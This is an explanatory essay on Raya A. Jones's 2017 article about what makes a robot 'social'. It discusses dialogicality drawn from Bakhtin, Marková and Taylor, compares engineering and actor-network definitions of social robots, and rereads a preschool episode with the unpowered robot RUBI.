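# Raya A. Jones on what makes a robot "social"

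## The paper, its author and the ideas it draws on

*What makes a robot ‘social’?* (2017) is an article by Raya A. Jones, a psychologist at Cardiff University, in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. Engineers build social robots to deal with people directly, for instance as companions, carers or classroom aids. A 2003 survey of the field listed the minimal criteria for calling a robot social as an open question, and Jones found it still open fourteen years later.

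Jones herself argues that a robot is authentically social only if it can take part in dialogical action. She borrows the term from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who uses it for the shared activity in which a person comes to be an "I" with a position towards others. The robot would need what she calls a voice, meaning a point of view from which someone speaks or acts. In her conclusion she adds that the robot must take part "autonomously and inescapably". "Autonomously" rules out the many robots that are teleoperated, meaning that a hidden operator controls them from a distance. "Inescapably" is harder to interpret, and Jones does not explain it. She presents all this as a necessary condition and does not say what would be sufficient.

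Jones argues that roboticists slip into describing their machines as persons. Social scientists who study technology credit the same machines with social agency because of what people do around them. She thinks both groups neglect the psychology of the people involved.

Jones sets aside whether a future machine could meet her criterion, since that would take her into the debates on machine consciousness. She focuses on how people were talking about social robots at the time of writing, when the newest product she discussed was iPal, a humanoid companion for children that Avatar Mind introduced in autumn 2016. She writes that the criterion's absence from engineers' discussions is significant, whether or not they could ever use it as a benchmark.

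### Jones's other work

Jones took her doctorate at Cardiff in 1996, and her profile at The Conversation lists her as Reader in Social Sciences at Cardiff from 1997. The profile describes her work on self and identity as Jungian (based on Carl Jung's depth psychology), dialogical, and social constructionist (holding that people make selves and social categories in their dealings with one another). The robot paper belongs mostly to the dialogical strand.

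Jones had been writing about robots for some years before this paper. In a 2013 article on relationalism, she described a nascent "relational turn" in robotics, a growing interest in long-term relationships between people and machines. She then wrote *Personhood and Social Robotics*, a book about how technology-centred talk constructs machines as "us" and what becomes of human beings in that talk. Routledge published it in November 2015, according to its entry in Britain's 2021 research assessment, though Jones cites it as 2016. *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare* (2018), which followed the robot paper, is a study of how websites present robots that look after children. In it, she argues that the label "robot nanny" brings to mind an android Mary Poppins and so distracts from a likelier danger, that busy parents will leave infants alone and watch them through a device.

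### Two research fields and a theory about objects

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social-scientific study of how people make and use science and technology. Many STS researchers are ethnographers who observe a laboratory or classroom and try to describe impartially what happens there. Jones's paper appeared in one of the field's journals, *Social Studies of Science*, so Jones was criticising the journal's own readers.

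Human-robot interaction (HRI) is a research field, mainly in engineering and psychology, that studies and designs how people and robots interact. It covers rescue and industrial robots as well as companions. Its first annual conference took place in Salt Lake City in March 2006. Jones is concerned with social robotics, and she stresses that it differs from the rest of HRI because interacting with a companion robot is itself the task, whereas a rescue robot and its operator work on a task outside them both.

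Actor-network theory (ANT), associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, counts anything that makes a difference to a course of action as an actor, objects included. Latour's example is the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman". It slows drivers down, as a police officer would, and so helps enforce the law, although it looks nothing like an officer. An actor in this sense does not need a mind. Jones cites a survey by Sayes that classifies the ways of treating nonhumans as agents, and notes that none implies that an artefact has intentions.

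Jones begins from a tension between actor-network theory (ANT) and what roboticists say. Some roboticists want to build an artificial person. In 2006, for instance, MacDorman and Cowley proposed that the field adopt that goal and define "person" without presuming human superiority. Roboticists who talk this way treat a robot as special because it resembles us and differs from ordinary, inert things. ANT removes that contrast because it already counts ordinary things, such as speed bumps, as actors, so being an actor doesn't set a robot apart.

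Jones concedes that the tension is no problem for anyone willing to accept several ontologies, or accounts of what kinds of thing exist. But the two ways of talking meet when STS scholars observe robots in use, and she thinks "social" then starts to cover very different things. A robot may be social because it passes for a person, or because it changes what people do. She wants a third sense, which she takes from a tradition that neither field had used much.

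### From dialogue to dialogicality

The tradition goes back to Mikhail Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist. In 1961, while reworking a book on Dostoevsky, he wrote that human consciousness is dialogic by nature and that "To live means to participate in dialogue". Jones quotes the passage at length in *Towards Dialogic Epistemology* (2017), her article on Bakhtin from the same year. A person takes part in this dialogue with eyes, lips, hands and deeds, not only through speech. Bakhtin counted even a silence as an utterance if it responds to something and draws a reaction. A voice, in this usage, is a particular orientation to the world. When only one mind thinks and speaks, it faces what Bakhtin called "a voiceless thing". Jones uses the same words for the switched-off robot in the preschool scene that she reinterprets.

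Bakhtin's idea of "voice" doesn't quite suit her argument, however, because he found voices in texts as readily as in people. For him, a novel acquires a voice whenever somebody reads it and responds, and the reader partly creates that voice. Jones acknowledges in the article on Bakhtin that he put the utterance before the human subject, and that psychologists depart from him when they build theories of the self on his work. If she used "voice" in his sense in the robot paper, an attentive child might give a robot a voice just by responding to it. She needs a voice that belongs to someone, and she takes that idea from later writers.

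The definition of dialogicality comes from the social psychologist Ivana Marková (2003), who describes it in *Constitution of the Self* as the human mind's capacity to conceive, create and communicate about social realities in terms of an "Alter", or other. She was arguing against theories that treat communication as a way of closing the gap between minds. She objected that if people only merged with one another, it would be hard to explain how anyone changes or comes up with anything new. Bakhtin had asked what he would gain if another person fused with him. In Marková's account, speakers dispute and judge what they hear, and in doing so acknowledge each other as co-authors of their ideas. She concludes that dialogicality implies "responsiveness and responsibility", because words have force only if speakers commit themselves to them.

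Jones condenses this into taking a personal stance and having others recognise it as one. Marková's definition refers to the *human* mind, which would exclude robots from the start. Jones's paraphrase drops "human" and refers only to a mental capacity, so a machine could conceivably have it, as a paper proposing a criterion for robots needs to allow.

An apology shows how taking a stance differs from taking a turn. A caller on hold hears a recorded "Sorry to keep you waiting" at the point in the exchange where an apology belongs. A friend who uses the same words after arriving forty minutes late also admits a fault towards another person, who can accept or refuse the apology and can remind her of it the next time she is late. Nobody can hold the recording to anything. If the caller complains to the company, its people have to answer for the words.

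Jones similarly distinguishes looking at someone from making eye contact. She also separates a conversation, which a researcher can record and analyse, from the "dialogical space" between the people having it, which she calls unobservable and unanalysable. She thinks programmers may enable a robot to take turns but cannot translate this space into algorithms. However, if nobody can observe the space, it is hard to see how anyone would establish that a robot had entered it.

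### Taylor's space and Hermans's many voices

Taylor explains how such a space comes about with a small example, which Laitinen (2021) discusses in *Entre Nous*. Two strangers are travelling through a southern country in stifling heat, and one says to the other, "Whew, it's hot." Neither learns anything from the remark, since both knew it was hot and each knew that the other knew. But the heat has now become a matter between them, something that is there "for us", and the two strangers have become an "I" and a "you" within a "we". Wiping one's brow with a smile would have the same effect without words. Taylor's other examples include two people at either end of a saw and a couple dancing, as Rothfork records in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, a set of teaching notes. The sawing is one action because the partners share an understanding of what they are doing together.

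Taylor goes further and holds that people become selves in such shared spaces, where a child first attends to the world together with adults and only gradually learns that its own view may differ from theirs. Laitinen accepts that this may be right about infants but doubts that it settles the question for adults, whose conversations already require an "I" on each side. Jones follows Taylor in holding that the "I" takes shape in dialogical action, which a two-year-old has yet to grow into with adult help.

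Jones tends to follow the American theorist G. H. Mead on what makes an act social. She takes from him the idea that a social act is a whole that nobody can understand by examining one participant's behaviour at a time. But she agrees with Taylor that Mead's behaviourism could not account for a subject who knows itself as an "I".

The sense of "inescapably" in her criterion probably also comes from Taylor, who holds that human beings exist inescapably in a space of ethical questions. In *Contemporary challenges to dialogicality* (2017), Marková makes the related point that a person cannot remain neutral towards another, because even no response is a response. Someone who leaves a friend's message unanswered for a month communicates something to the friend, even without meaning to, but a robot that is silent because its battery is flat is not ignoring anyone.

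The remaining idea is that dialogue also takes place within a person. In *Dialogical Self Theory*, Hermans and Hermans-Konopka describe the self as a "society of mind" made up of several "I-positions", or voices, that disagree and bargain much as people do. A smoker who worries about her health, for example, comes to an agreement with herself. A man hears his mother's criticism in her absence because her voice has become one of his I-positions. Jones uses the theory to say that for a companion robot to become a "significant other" to a child, the child would have to experience the robot's voice, by which she means here a "position of consciousness", as distinct from the voices of the people the child regularly deals with.

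Hermans and Hermans-Konopka are less categorical than Jones. They ask when and under which conditions dialogue is possible, rather than whether a person is dialogical, and they say that large differences in power are one thing that can prevent it. For Jones, a robot either meets her criterion or does not, and she writes, quoting her own book, that robots have not yet entered the dialogical space except in human imagination.

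### Reading for what is missing

Jones based the paper on published material, from engineering papers and conference announcements to ethnographies and the advertising for iPal, and collected no new observations. Her epigraph is the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's remark that the most complicated machines "are made only with words", and she mostly examines robots as they are described in writing. She likens her approach to deconstruction in the manner of the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and looks for "the meaningful absences" in what people write about social robots.

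Jones looks for places where a writer's wording implies more than the writer has argued for. An engineer may set out to discuss a patient's trust in a machine and, a sentence later, be writing about love and friendship. Jones calls such moves "semiotic slippages". She reasons that people who talk about a robot as if it were a person have granted it dialogicality without noticing. She calls her thesis about authentic sociality a premise, and uses it to identify these slippages. The slippages do not prove the premise, because a reader who rejects it could accept every one of her examples and conclude only that some roboticists write loosely.

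Jones does not say how she chose her texts, and she does not count anything in them. She writes that the dialogical dimension is "seldom" an issue for theorists and "often" implied by their language, but her quotations show only that such language exists, not how common it is. She would probably not be much troubled by a request for a second reader. When someone commenting on a draft of her Bakhtin article suggested that several researchers should analyse the texts, she replied that more readers would mean more readings, and that agreement among them does not uncover a text's true meaning. That is a reasonable view of interpretation, but it does not support her claims about frequency.

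Jones uses the same method for her longest example, the preschool scene, which she takes from Alač, Movellan and Tanaka's *When a robot is social*, an observational study in the same journal. She worked from the published transcript and description, and she admits that it is difficult to tell exactly what was going on without hearing the tone of voice or seeing whether the child smiled.

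## How engineers define a social robot, and what Jones finds missing

The engineering definitions that Jones examines differ mainly on what makes a robot social. Some engineers say it is a set of skills built into the machine. Others, from about the mid-2000s, say it is the judgement of the people who deal with the machine.

### Skills built into the machine

In the late 1940s Grey Walter built two small robots that each carried a headlamp and steered towards light. They circled each other as if dancing, though neither recognised the other. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn begin with these machines in *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (2002), the long version of the 2003 survey that left the minimal criteria open. They then describe robots modelled on ants, which push boxes or sort objects in groups where no individual matters. They distinguish both kinds from robots meant to deal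 with others as individuals.

The survey uses Dautenhahn and Billard's 1999 definition for robots that deal with individuals. It defines social robots as embodied agents that recognise each other, engage in social interactions, and communicate with and learn from each other. They also "possess histories", meaning they interpret the world in terms of their own experience. Jones objects that this treats sociality as a trait that certain organisms have and that an engineer could copy. She leaves out a clause when she quotes the definition, which places social robots in "a heterogeneous group: a society of robots or humans". The original definition therefore included group membership. This does little to answer her objection, because Dautenhahn and Billard do not explain what makes a group a society, and the rest of the definition is a list of abilities.

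Dautenhahn gave a biological reason for this approach in 2007. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, complex thought and large brains evolved in humans and other animals in response to complicated group life. If that is right, social skill is part of intelligence, and engineers should not treat it as an extra that makes a product more appealing. Jones grants that human sociality has a biological basis, but replies that a capacity for social interaction does not make everything we do social. A woman descaling a kettle alone still has all her social capacities, but she is not performing a social act. Similarly, we could not tell from a list of a robot's capacities which of its actions were social.

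Dautenhahn's 2007 paper also distinguishes several kinds of social robot. A socially evocative robot, for example, counts as social because of the responses it draws from people, while a socially interactive one has skills for interacting and communicating. Fong and colleagues list seven abilities of socially interactive robots, among them expressing or perceiving emotions, maintaining relationships and communicating "with high-level dialogue". A robot could hold such dialogue without taking a stance on anything. Fong and colleagues also allow designers to aim only for the appearance of social intelligence, and note that recorded speech may be enough for some uses. Duffy went further in 2006 and wrote that "if the fake is good enough" people can effectively perceive a robot as having consciousness and free will.

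Meister, who approached the question from sociology in 2014, also looked inside the robot for what makes it social. He wanted social robots to have frames and scripts, meaning stored knowledge of a type of situation and of what usually happens in it. A robot waiter with a restaurant script would expect a diner who closes the menu to order soon. Jones sides with Alač against this proposal, on the grounds that children and teachers already deal meaningfully with robots that have no such scripts. But this agreement is awkward, because Jones defines dialogicality as a mental capacity and so also requires something inside the robot. She adds the requirement that people recognise the robot as taking a stance, which no designer can guarantee.

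### The observer's judgement

Hegel and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a social robot is "a robot plus a social interface". They used "social interface" to mean all the attributes by which an observer judges the robot to be a social partner. Jones sees in such statements a subtle "paradigm shift", from sociality as a trait to sociality as something that emerges from interaction. She conflates being judged social with interacting socially. Someone can judge a robot from across the room without interacting with it, and the definition given by Hegel and colleagues requires only the judgement.

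When Sherry Turkle visited Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, the robot Cog made eye contact and followed her movements, and she had to fight an instinct to react to "him" as a person. Jones comments that this illusion is not the same as actually interacting. The case is also a problem for Hegel and colleagues, because their definition does not settle whether Turkle's instinct to treat Cog as a person should count, or her considered opinion that it was not one.

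In 2006 Kahn and colleagues separated what a humanoid robot is from what people take it to be. They set out a strong and a weak claim about each:

| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Ontological** (what the robot is) | Future humanoids will actually become human | They will remain artificial, although they appear human |
| **Psychological** (what people take it to be) | People will regard the humanoid as human | People will continue to regard it as a machine |

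Jones adds a phenomenological criterion: how far people experience the encounter as one with a sentient being. This fits Turkle's visit better than any of the four claims, which all concern being human rather than being social. Few people would deny that dogs are social, even though they aren't human. Jones's own criterion is ontological because it concerns what the robot can do, not only what people believe about it. But a robot could presumably meet it without becoming human.

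An android in an Austrian café raises a harder problem for anyone who relies on observers. Straub (2016) documented how visitors responded to the android, a replica of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Even when it only turned its head towards people who approached, they behaved differently than when it was idling. When an operator controlled it remotely so that it could interact fully, visitors seemed to give it an identity of its own and forget about the operator. Jones accepts this method, known as the Wizard of Oz technique, as a way for engineers to find out what to build next. For a social scientist who wants to know how a technology enters people's lives, she thinks it raises the question of "exactly what we are seeing". The visitors were dealing with a human operator, hidden behind an android that simulated a mind it did not have.

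Straub defined a social agent much more strictly than the visitors' reactions would suggest. The definition requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to see its actions as its own, and to relate to other such agents through "reciprocal expectations". It draws on Helmuth Plessner's idea of "ex-centric positionality", which Lindemann and Matsuzaki (2014) also favour in *Constructing the Robot's Position* because it does not exclude any entity from the social world in advance. Reciprocal expectations are close to what Jones asks for, although she does not mention this part of the study. But Straub measured the visitors' eye contact, mimicry, smiles and utterances, and visitors may smile at an android that expects nothing of them. Jackson and Williams (2021) object in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* that these measures do not cover everything in the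 definition.

### What makes an act social

Dominey and Warneken (2011) used a robot that did not look human. Their "Cooperator" was a plain robot arm with a two-finger gripper. It took turns with a person placing the pieces of a wooden puzzle and responded to spoken commands. They drew on Michael Tomasello's theory that humans evolved a unique capacity to share goals and intentions. Because the arm did the task as a person did, they presented it as proof that programmers can translate the mental process behind this capacity into algorithms.

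Thompson and colleagues replied in 2013 that Dominey and Warneken had misunderstood shared intentionality. Dominey and Warneken had looked for what makes cooperation possible, whereas philosophers who discuss shared intentions want to explain what makes an act social. Similarly, an account of the muscles that lift an arm does not explain why lifting it in a meeting counts as a vote.

Jones answers the philosophers' question with Mead's idea of the social act, which Mead defined in 1934 as "a dynamic whole". Each stimulus and response within the act implies the whole process. Suppose a customer holds out a banknote at a till. The gesture is a payment because the cashier has rung up the goods and will take the note and give change. In an empty shop, the same gesture would not be a payment. A researcher who recorded each person's movements separately would have two accurate records, but neither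 would show the purchase.

This is why Jones complains that HRI researchers often study one person and one robot as if they had no social surroundings. She notes that some researchers have begun to include more people. One experiment indicated that people's opinion of an android depends partly on whether they have seen someone else make eye contact with it. In care homes for the elderly, Wada and Shibata found that Paro, a robotic baby seal, encouraged residents to communicate with each other. But Jones thinks that the social act "vanishes from sight" when researchers turn such observations into probabilities of behaviour. A critic might fairly reply that this goes too far, because a count of conversations is still evidence that people talked more around the seal, which a close description of one afternoon could not establish.

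Jones may also be unfair to Tanaka and Movellan, who wrote in 2006 that a simple electronic circuit could provide "an index" of the quality of a social interaction. She replies that nobody can build dialogicality into a few switches. This answers a stronger claim than the one she quotes, because an index only has to track a quality, as a thermometer tracks a fever.

Mead's definition is effective against the trait definitions, because a list of one participant's abilities cannot describe what happens between several. But it does not exclude robots, because the person, the arm and the puzzle also make up a whole in which each move depends on the others. Jones needs Taylor's further point, that a participant in dialogue is an "I" with a position, to deny that the arm is a social agent. The arm puts its piece where the command requires and has no opinion about where the piece should go.

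### "Working together", trust and friendship

Jones thinks engineers often supply this missing "I" through their choice of words. Goodrich and Schultz, in a 2007 review of HRI, defined interaction as "the process of working together to accomplish a goal". For a rescue robot and its operator, the phrase means little more than that their actions fit together. For a companion robot, where the interaction is the task, it begins to suggest two parties who share a purpose. But Jones herself applies the phrase to companion robots, and she does not quote a social roboticist who does so.

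The slide from trust to love and friendship that Jones found in Diocaretz and van den Herik (2009) is better evidence. They wrote that a patient's relationship with a healthcare robot involves "inherent trust in order to build love and friendship". People trust their brakes and may love an old car without wondering whether it loves them back. But friendship is normally mutual, so using the word here implies that the robot is someone who could trust the patient in return.

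*Artificial Empathy in Therapy and Healthcare* uses similar wording, describing robots as having "the potential to initiate interpersonal interactions", which literally means interactions between persons. According to the more carefully worded *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, specialists in social robotics want to build machines that rise from instruments to "interlocutors", but "in the perspective of their human users". With that qualification, the statement is about how users see the robot and does not imply that it is a person.

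### Jones's own working definition

Jones defines the robots usually called social as physically embodied intelligent systems that "enter social spaces in community and domestic settings". This definition excludes search engines and automated response systems, which have no body, and makes people's experience of the robot the main test. She writes that a robot nurse might enter a patient's social space, while a robot surgeon or janitor in the same hospital would not.

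Strictly speaking, the definition also excludes labour-saving appliances. But Jones reports a study of American households in which people gave their robot vacuum cleaners names, genders and personalities. If people's experience of a robot determines whether it is social, she would probably have to count the vacuum cleaner as a social robot.

This working definition is compatible with her stricter criterion, since she can describe which machines people call social and still hold that none of them is authentically so. But the two do not fit together neatly. The working definition explains social robots in terms of social spaces, which she identifies by how people experience the robot, and this brings her close to Hegel and colleagues' observer. Unlike the stricter criterion, the working definition also requires a body. A program without a body might therefore be authentically social without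 being a social robot, if it could take a stance and others recognised that stance. So the stricter criterion applies just as well to programs that converse using a language model.

### Later definitions

Trait definitions continued after the shift that Jones described. Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, define social robots as "deliberately designed to interact with humans in a social way", which leaves "social" unexplained. They then rely on the abilities that Fong and colleagues had listed. A robot needs only one of these, so communicating through lights would be enough. *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* uses a definition by Bartneck and Forlizzi, who require a robot to follow the behavioural norms that people expect of it. This is somewhat closer to Jones's view, because norms belong to a community, but a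 robot can follow a norm without being answerable for breaking it.

Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021), in *What Makes a Robot Social?*, still found no agreed definition. They report that Sarrica and colleagues analysed definitions in articles from one robotics journal between 2009 and 2015. These definitions commonly describe a robot that has a body and some autonomy, and that communicates, cooperates and makes decisions. They also include the judgement of observers, who interpret the robot's behaviour as social according to current norms.

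Users in a long-term study of home robots, which Henschel and colleagues also describe, wanted more than this. They mentioned two-way interaction most often. They also wanted the robot to show thoughts and feelings, and a smaller number of comments concerned mutual respect. They kept comparing the robot with their friends, and it disappointed them. Users therefore asked for part of what Jones finds missing from the engineers' definitions. Henschel and colleagues, who do not cite Jones, recommend that roboticists learn more from psychology and neuroscience. This would help explain how people respond to robots but would not answer Thompson and colleagues' question about what makes an act social.

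Jackson and Williams offer a more developed theory. They counted at least 45 papers at the field's main conference between 2011 and 2020 that used the terms "social agent" or "social agency", often with no definition. They define a social action as one that threatens or affirms another's "face", a term from Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness for the public self-image that people want to protect. Negative face is the claim to freedom from imposition, and positive face is the wish to have others approve of one's self-image and wants. SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks for several months, threatened people's negative face when it asked them to move out of its way and affirmed their positive face when it complimented their choice of snack.

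Brown and Levinson give the weight of a threat to face as

*W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R*

where *D* is the social distance between speaker *S* and hearer *H*, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how great an imposition the act is in that culture and situation. Asking a stranger for a lift to the airport weighs more than asking a sister, because *D* is larger. Jackson and Williams accept that nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and they use the formula to show what face depends on.

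A social agent must also be an agent, which for Jackson and Williams means that it interacts with its environment, can change its state without being prompted, and can change its own rules through interaction. Whether a robot qualifies depends on what the observer knows about it, which they call the level of abstraction. SnackBot steered itself, but an operator chose its destinations and selected what it said. It was a social agent to someone ordering a snack but not to its developers, although for them the robot and its operator together might be one. The café android was likewise a social agent to visitors who forgot its operator, while anyone who kept the operator in mind would have credited the operator with the agency.

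This theory meets part of Jones's objection because it defines social action by its effect on another person rather than by a list of skills. Jackson and Williams also agree with her that imagination is not enough, and they exclude dolls and axes, which Pollini was willing to treat as temporary social agents. But their robot has no face of its own, so it can affect a person's face, for example by embarrassing them, without being open to embarrassment itself. They write that even if a programmer made it respond badly to insults, it would still have no face from the developer's point of view. Jones's criterion is meant to rule out such one-sided relations.

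Jackson and Williams discuss Alač and Straub but do not cite Jones. They leave out intentions and goals because a typical user cannot observe them in a robot. This reasoning is a serious difficulty for Jones because she calls the dialogical space unobservable.

Sociologists also disagree about how alike two parties must be to interact. Pfadenhauer (2016), in *On the Sociality of Social Robots*, contrasts a model in which each person assumes that the other is "like me" with one in which the other is alien and can never really be understood. A robot would probably fit the second model more easily. Jones's position falls between the two, since the speakers in Marková's account of dialogue remain different from one another but can still hold each other to what they say.

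In *Robot sociality*, Bickhard asks almost the same question as Jones, whether interactions with robots could be genuinely social or only appear so. He also raises a possible reason the question may be unnecessary. Simulating the running of a program amounts to running it, so perhaps a robot that simulates being social is social. This seems right for some activities, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. It is less clear that a machine that simulates promising has promised, because a promise requires someone others can blame for breaking it.

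## The unpowered robot in the preschool: two readings of one scene

In the mid-2000s, a robotics team at the University of California San Diego regularly took RUBI, a plump, three-foot robot in yellow cloth, to the university's preschool. Morana Alač, an ethnographer, accompanied them with a camcorder. Alač and colleagues chose two episodes from more than two years of material for their 2011 paper. In the first, the only one Jones reinterprets, RUBI has no power but still ends up at the centre of a game. In the second, a robot moves and giggles while an adult ignores it, and the toddlers walk out.

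The team watched what went wrong in the preschool, altered the robot on campus and came back. The transcript of each episode records line by line what people said, where they looked and what they did with their hands. Alač and colleagues interpreted it with the help of Alač's long acquaintance with the classroom. They picked sessions that the roboticists regarded as failures, because a breakdown exposes work that nobody notices when things run smoothly. This is a sensible way to find out how something is done, but two chosen sessions cannot show how often toddlers behaved like this. The paper reports only that similar situations were frequent.

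The lead researcher in both episodes, who moved the robot, was evidently Javier Movellan, one of the paper's three authors, since the teacher calls him "Javi".

### Greg and the toy pizza

When RUBI worked, it played a give-and-take game with the toddlers. Its screen showed a picture of a toy, a child put that toy in RUBI's right hand, a sensor recognised it, and RUBI thanked the child. The toddlers had done badly at the game the week before. On the day of the first episode, RUBI's batteries could not run its two computers, so the lead researcher and the teacher decided to rehearse the game without it. They sat on the floor with two girls, while RUBI stood forgotten behind the researcher. The teacher held up a toy pizza and explained that it looked like a pizza but wasn't real.

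Greg, who had just turned two, came in, watched the group and looked at RUBI. He put his hands on the toy pizza. When the teacher asked whether he wanted it, he let go and looked at RUBI again. The teacher passed it to the researcher, apparently thinking that Greg was interested in him. Greg grabbed it, ignored her prompt to say thank you, and stepped towards the robot. The researcher leaned over and waved RUBI's hand. "You wanna give it to Mama RUBI?" the teacher asked. Greg did, and the researcher said "Thank you!" in a high voice. For the rest of the session, the researcher kept moving RUBI's head and arm while Greg and the girls put toys in its hand.

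The two papers differ on who thanked Greg first. Alač and colleagues write that the researcher spoke first and the teacher followed, although a page later they attribute the high voice to the teacher. Jones writes that the teacher spoke first and the researcher followed. The order matters a little because a man who holds a robot's hand and talks in a high voice is speaking for the robot, whereas the teacher had just failed to get Greg to say thank you and may have been showing him how. If she spoke first, the scene looks more like a lesson in manners, which suits Jones's reading. Jones had the transcript but not the video, so she could not check who spoke first.

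### A body spread across the group

Alač and colleagues ask who was waving and who was talking when Greg handed over the pizza. The hand was RUBI's, but the researcher moved it and supplied the voice, and he moved it only because Greg kept looking that way. They conclude that RUBI became an actor in the game through the coordination of the whole group. The robot's machinery cannot explain this, because it was unpowered, and neither can a plan, because the adults had turned their backs on the robot.

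The idea behind this reading is "body-in-interaction", which Alač (2009) developed in *Moving Android* at a Japanese laboratory where roboticists were designing an android's movements. The laboratory described its robots as "unified with the environment" because sensors around the room fed them data. Alač agreed that a robot's body need not end at its skin, but she thought the focus on data-gathering left out how the roboticists she saw there used their own bodies to get a sense of how the machine should move. A body-in-interaction is a body while it is involved in social interaction. It emerges across people and things, so it does not coincide with any single physical body, human or mechanical.

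The give-and-take game assumes that one individual hands over an object and another says thank you. Alač and colleagues see "a deep-seated tension" between this assumption and the fact that it took several people to produce RUBI's half of the exchange. Jones replies that the tension exists only in academia, and that most people would say the researcher waved the hand and spoke.

### Make-believe and power

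Jones holds that RUBI talked and moved only in make-believe. The group's pretence did not make it a social being, just as Greg's gesture did not make the toy a real pizza. She objects particularly to the word "interlocutor" because it means a speaker, and when adults speak for a toy, as they often do, the voice is still theirs.

She also thinks the people were contesting control, though RUBI played no part in the contest. The teacher kept telling Greg what he wanted, and he resisted by taking his hand off the toy. When he seized the pizza, he took something that seemed to interest the adults. The researcher followed Greg's lead but kept control of the robot, and the teacher went on putting Greg's intentions into words for him. Jones connects this with dialogical action because the adults were drawing a child who could not yet speak for himself into a position of his own.

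The evidence for make-believe is better than the evidence for a power struggle. The teacher had begun calling the researcher "Papa RUBI" before Greg joined in, so a game of pretend family was already under way. Greg carried a toy past two adults to the robot, but he may just have wanted to play the game he had learned. Jones offers the power struggle only as one way the scene "could be read".

It is less clear that Greg was pretending. On other days the team controlled robots from behind a one-way screen, and Alač and colleagues never saw the team tell the children about this. Greg may have believed that RUBI took toys and thanked people, and expected it to do so again. Jones allows for this in her conclusion, and adds that he was not put off when the researcher visibly moved the robot. If Greg did believe this, his mistake would not give RUBI a point of view. The adults encouraged the mistake,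 and "make-believe" describes their behaviour better than his.

Alač describes a similar moment in *Points to and shakes the robot's hand* (2016). RUBI's program would not start, and two toddlers had slipped into the room before the team was ready. The lead researcher told them that RUBI was sleeping, although computer commands were flickering on its screen, and he shook its hand and said hello to it. Alač writes that he knew it was not asleep but had to act as if it were, because the toddlers were there, pointing and babbling at it. This is hard to tell apart from pretending. Alač argues that the situation led him to pretend, and Jones could accept that, since people often start pretending without planning to. Clark and Fischer use much the same example in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*: when a robot stops moving, people must decide whether the agent fell asleep or the battery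 died. The researcher told the toddlers that RUBI was asleep while his team worked on the fault.

### How one act opens the next

Jones uses the idea of an affordance to explain how a game can form around an inert robot. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for an action that something makes possible for a particular kind of creature. It does not depend on anyone's mood, so a chair affords sitting even to someone who would rather stand. Gibson was modifying Kurt Lewin's earlier notion of "valence", which does vary with the perceiver's state, as when a cake loses its appeal after a large meal.

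RUBI's hand could be moved, so any able-bodied person could wave it, whether or not the idea occurred to them. This is an affordance in Gibson's sense. The psychologist Alan Costall added "canonical" affordances, the uses that convention gives to an artefact. Dolls are for pretending with, and RUBI was enough like a doll to prompt pretence. Jones adds, from her own earlier work, that an object can also be available for use as a sign. The toy could stand for a pizza although nobody could eat it, and RUBI could stand for a person.

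All these opportunities existed before Greg came in, but others arose only as people acted. When Greg looked at RUBI, the researcher had an opening to wave the robot's hand. The wave gave Greg a recipient for the pizza, and when he handed it over, somebody had to say thank you. Jones calls this chain "autopoietic", or self-creating, and finds dialogue only in it. She grants that the robot and the toy were indispensable, but says the people's actions created the openings.

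This is probably the most useful part of her rereading, because it shows step by step how an object can become the centre of attention without doing anything. It is very close to the original analysis, from which she takes the main steps, but she attributes none of the acts in the chain to RUBI. A working robot would be harder to exclude. If RUBI had thanked Greg by itself, its thanks would have set up the next move just as the researcher's did. To deny that it was taking part in dialogue, Jones would have to rely on her requirement that a participant have a point of view.

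### What kind of agent RUBI was

Actor-network theory has no such requirement, and Jones considers what kind of agent RUBI would be under the theory. FutureLearn, an online course provider, explains that Latour's speed bump gives drivers a different reason to slow down, protecting their car's suspension instead of other people's safety. It also lets engineers who are nowhere near the road affect how people drive. RUBI was an agent in this sense because the toddlers and adults would not have behaved as they did without it. Its resemblance to a person would be irrelevant to whether it counted as an agent, although the resemblance helped to invite Greg's action.

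Edwin Sayes distinguished four senses in which the theory treats objects as agents, and a review on the sociology site The Society Pages summarises them. Jones discusses two of these, mediators and moral arrangements. The table's judgements about RUBI on the other two extend her argument.

| How an object acts | Example | RUBI in the pizza scene |
|---|---|---|
| It makes social relations last | A worn path that directs hikers | Yes, as a fixture of the classroom with a known game attached |
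| It mediates, changing relations and demanding new actions | A car, which people must learn to drive | Only weakly, since Greg did nothing he could not have done with a doll |
| It belongs to a moral or political arrangement | A car that will not start until the driver wears a seat belt | Indirectly, since the teacher used it to teach manners |
| It brings together actions from other times and places | Old roads that still shape a commute | Yes, through its designers' work and the toddlers' earlier sessions |

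A powered robot would be a mediator in a fuller sense. Jones cites a study in which children aged two and a half to six played with the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. They were affectionate to both, but AIBO startled them more often, and they tried more often to get it to respond.

On the moral sense, Latour himself asks whether the morality would be in the car's wiring or in the driver if a car refused to start without a fastened seat belt. At the preschool, the morality was plainly with the teachers. When another robot, QRIO, fell over, some children cried, and the researchers advised the teachers to say that it could not be damaged. The teachers instead taught the children to be careful, so that they would not learn that pushing each other down was acceptable.

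Sayes concludes that actor-network theory has only a "minimal conception of agency". Latour welcomed this account as "very balanced" in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), on his website. Replying to the review on The Society Pages, Sayes pointed out that his paper had criticised the theory for making it impossible to ask who is responsible, which is the question Jones cares about. If a badly placed speed bump damages a car, for example, the driver holds the council responsible.

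### Puppets and constructions

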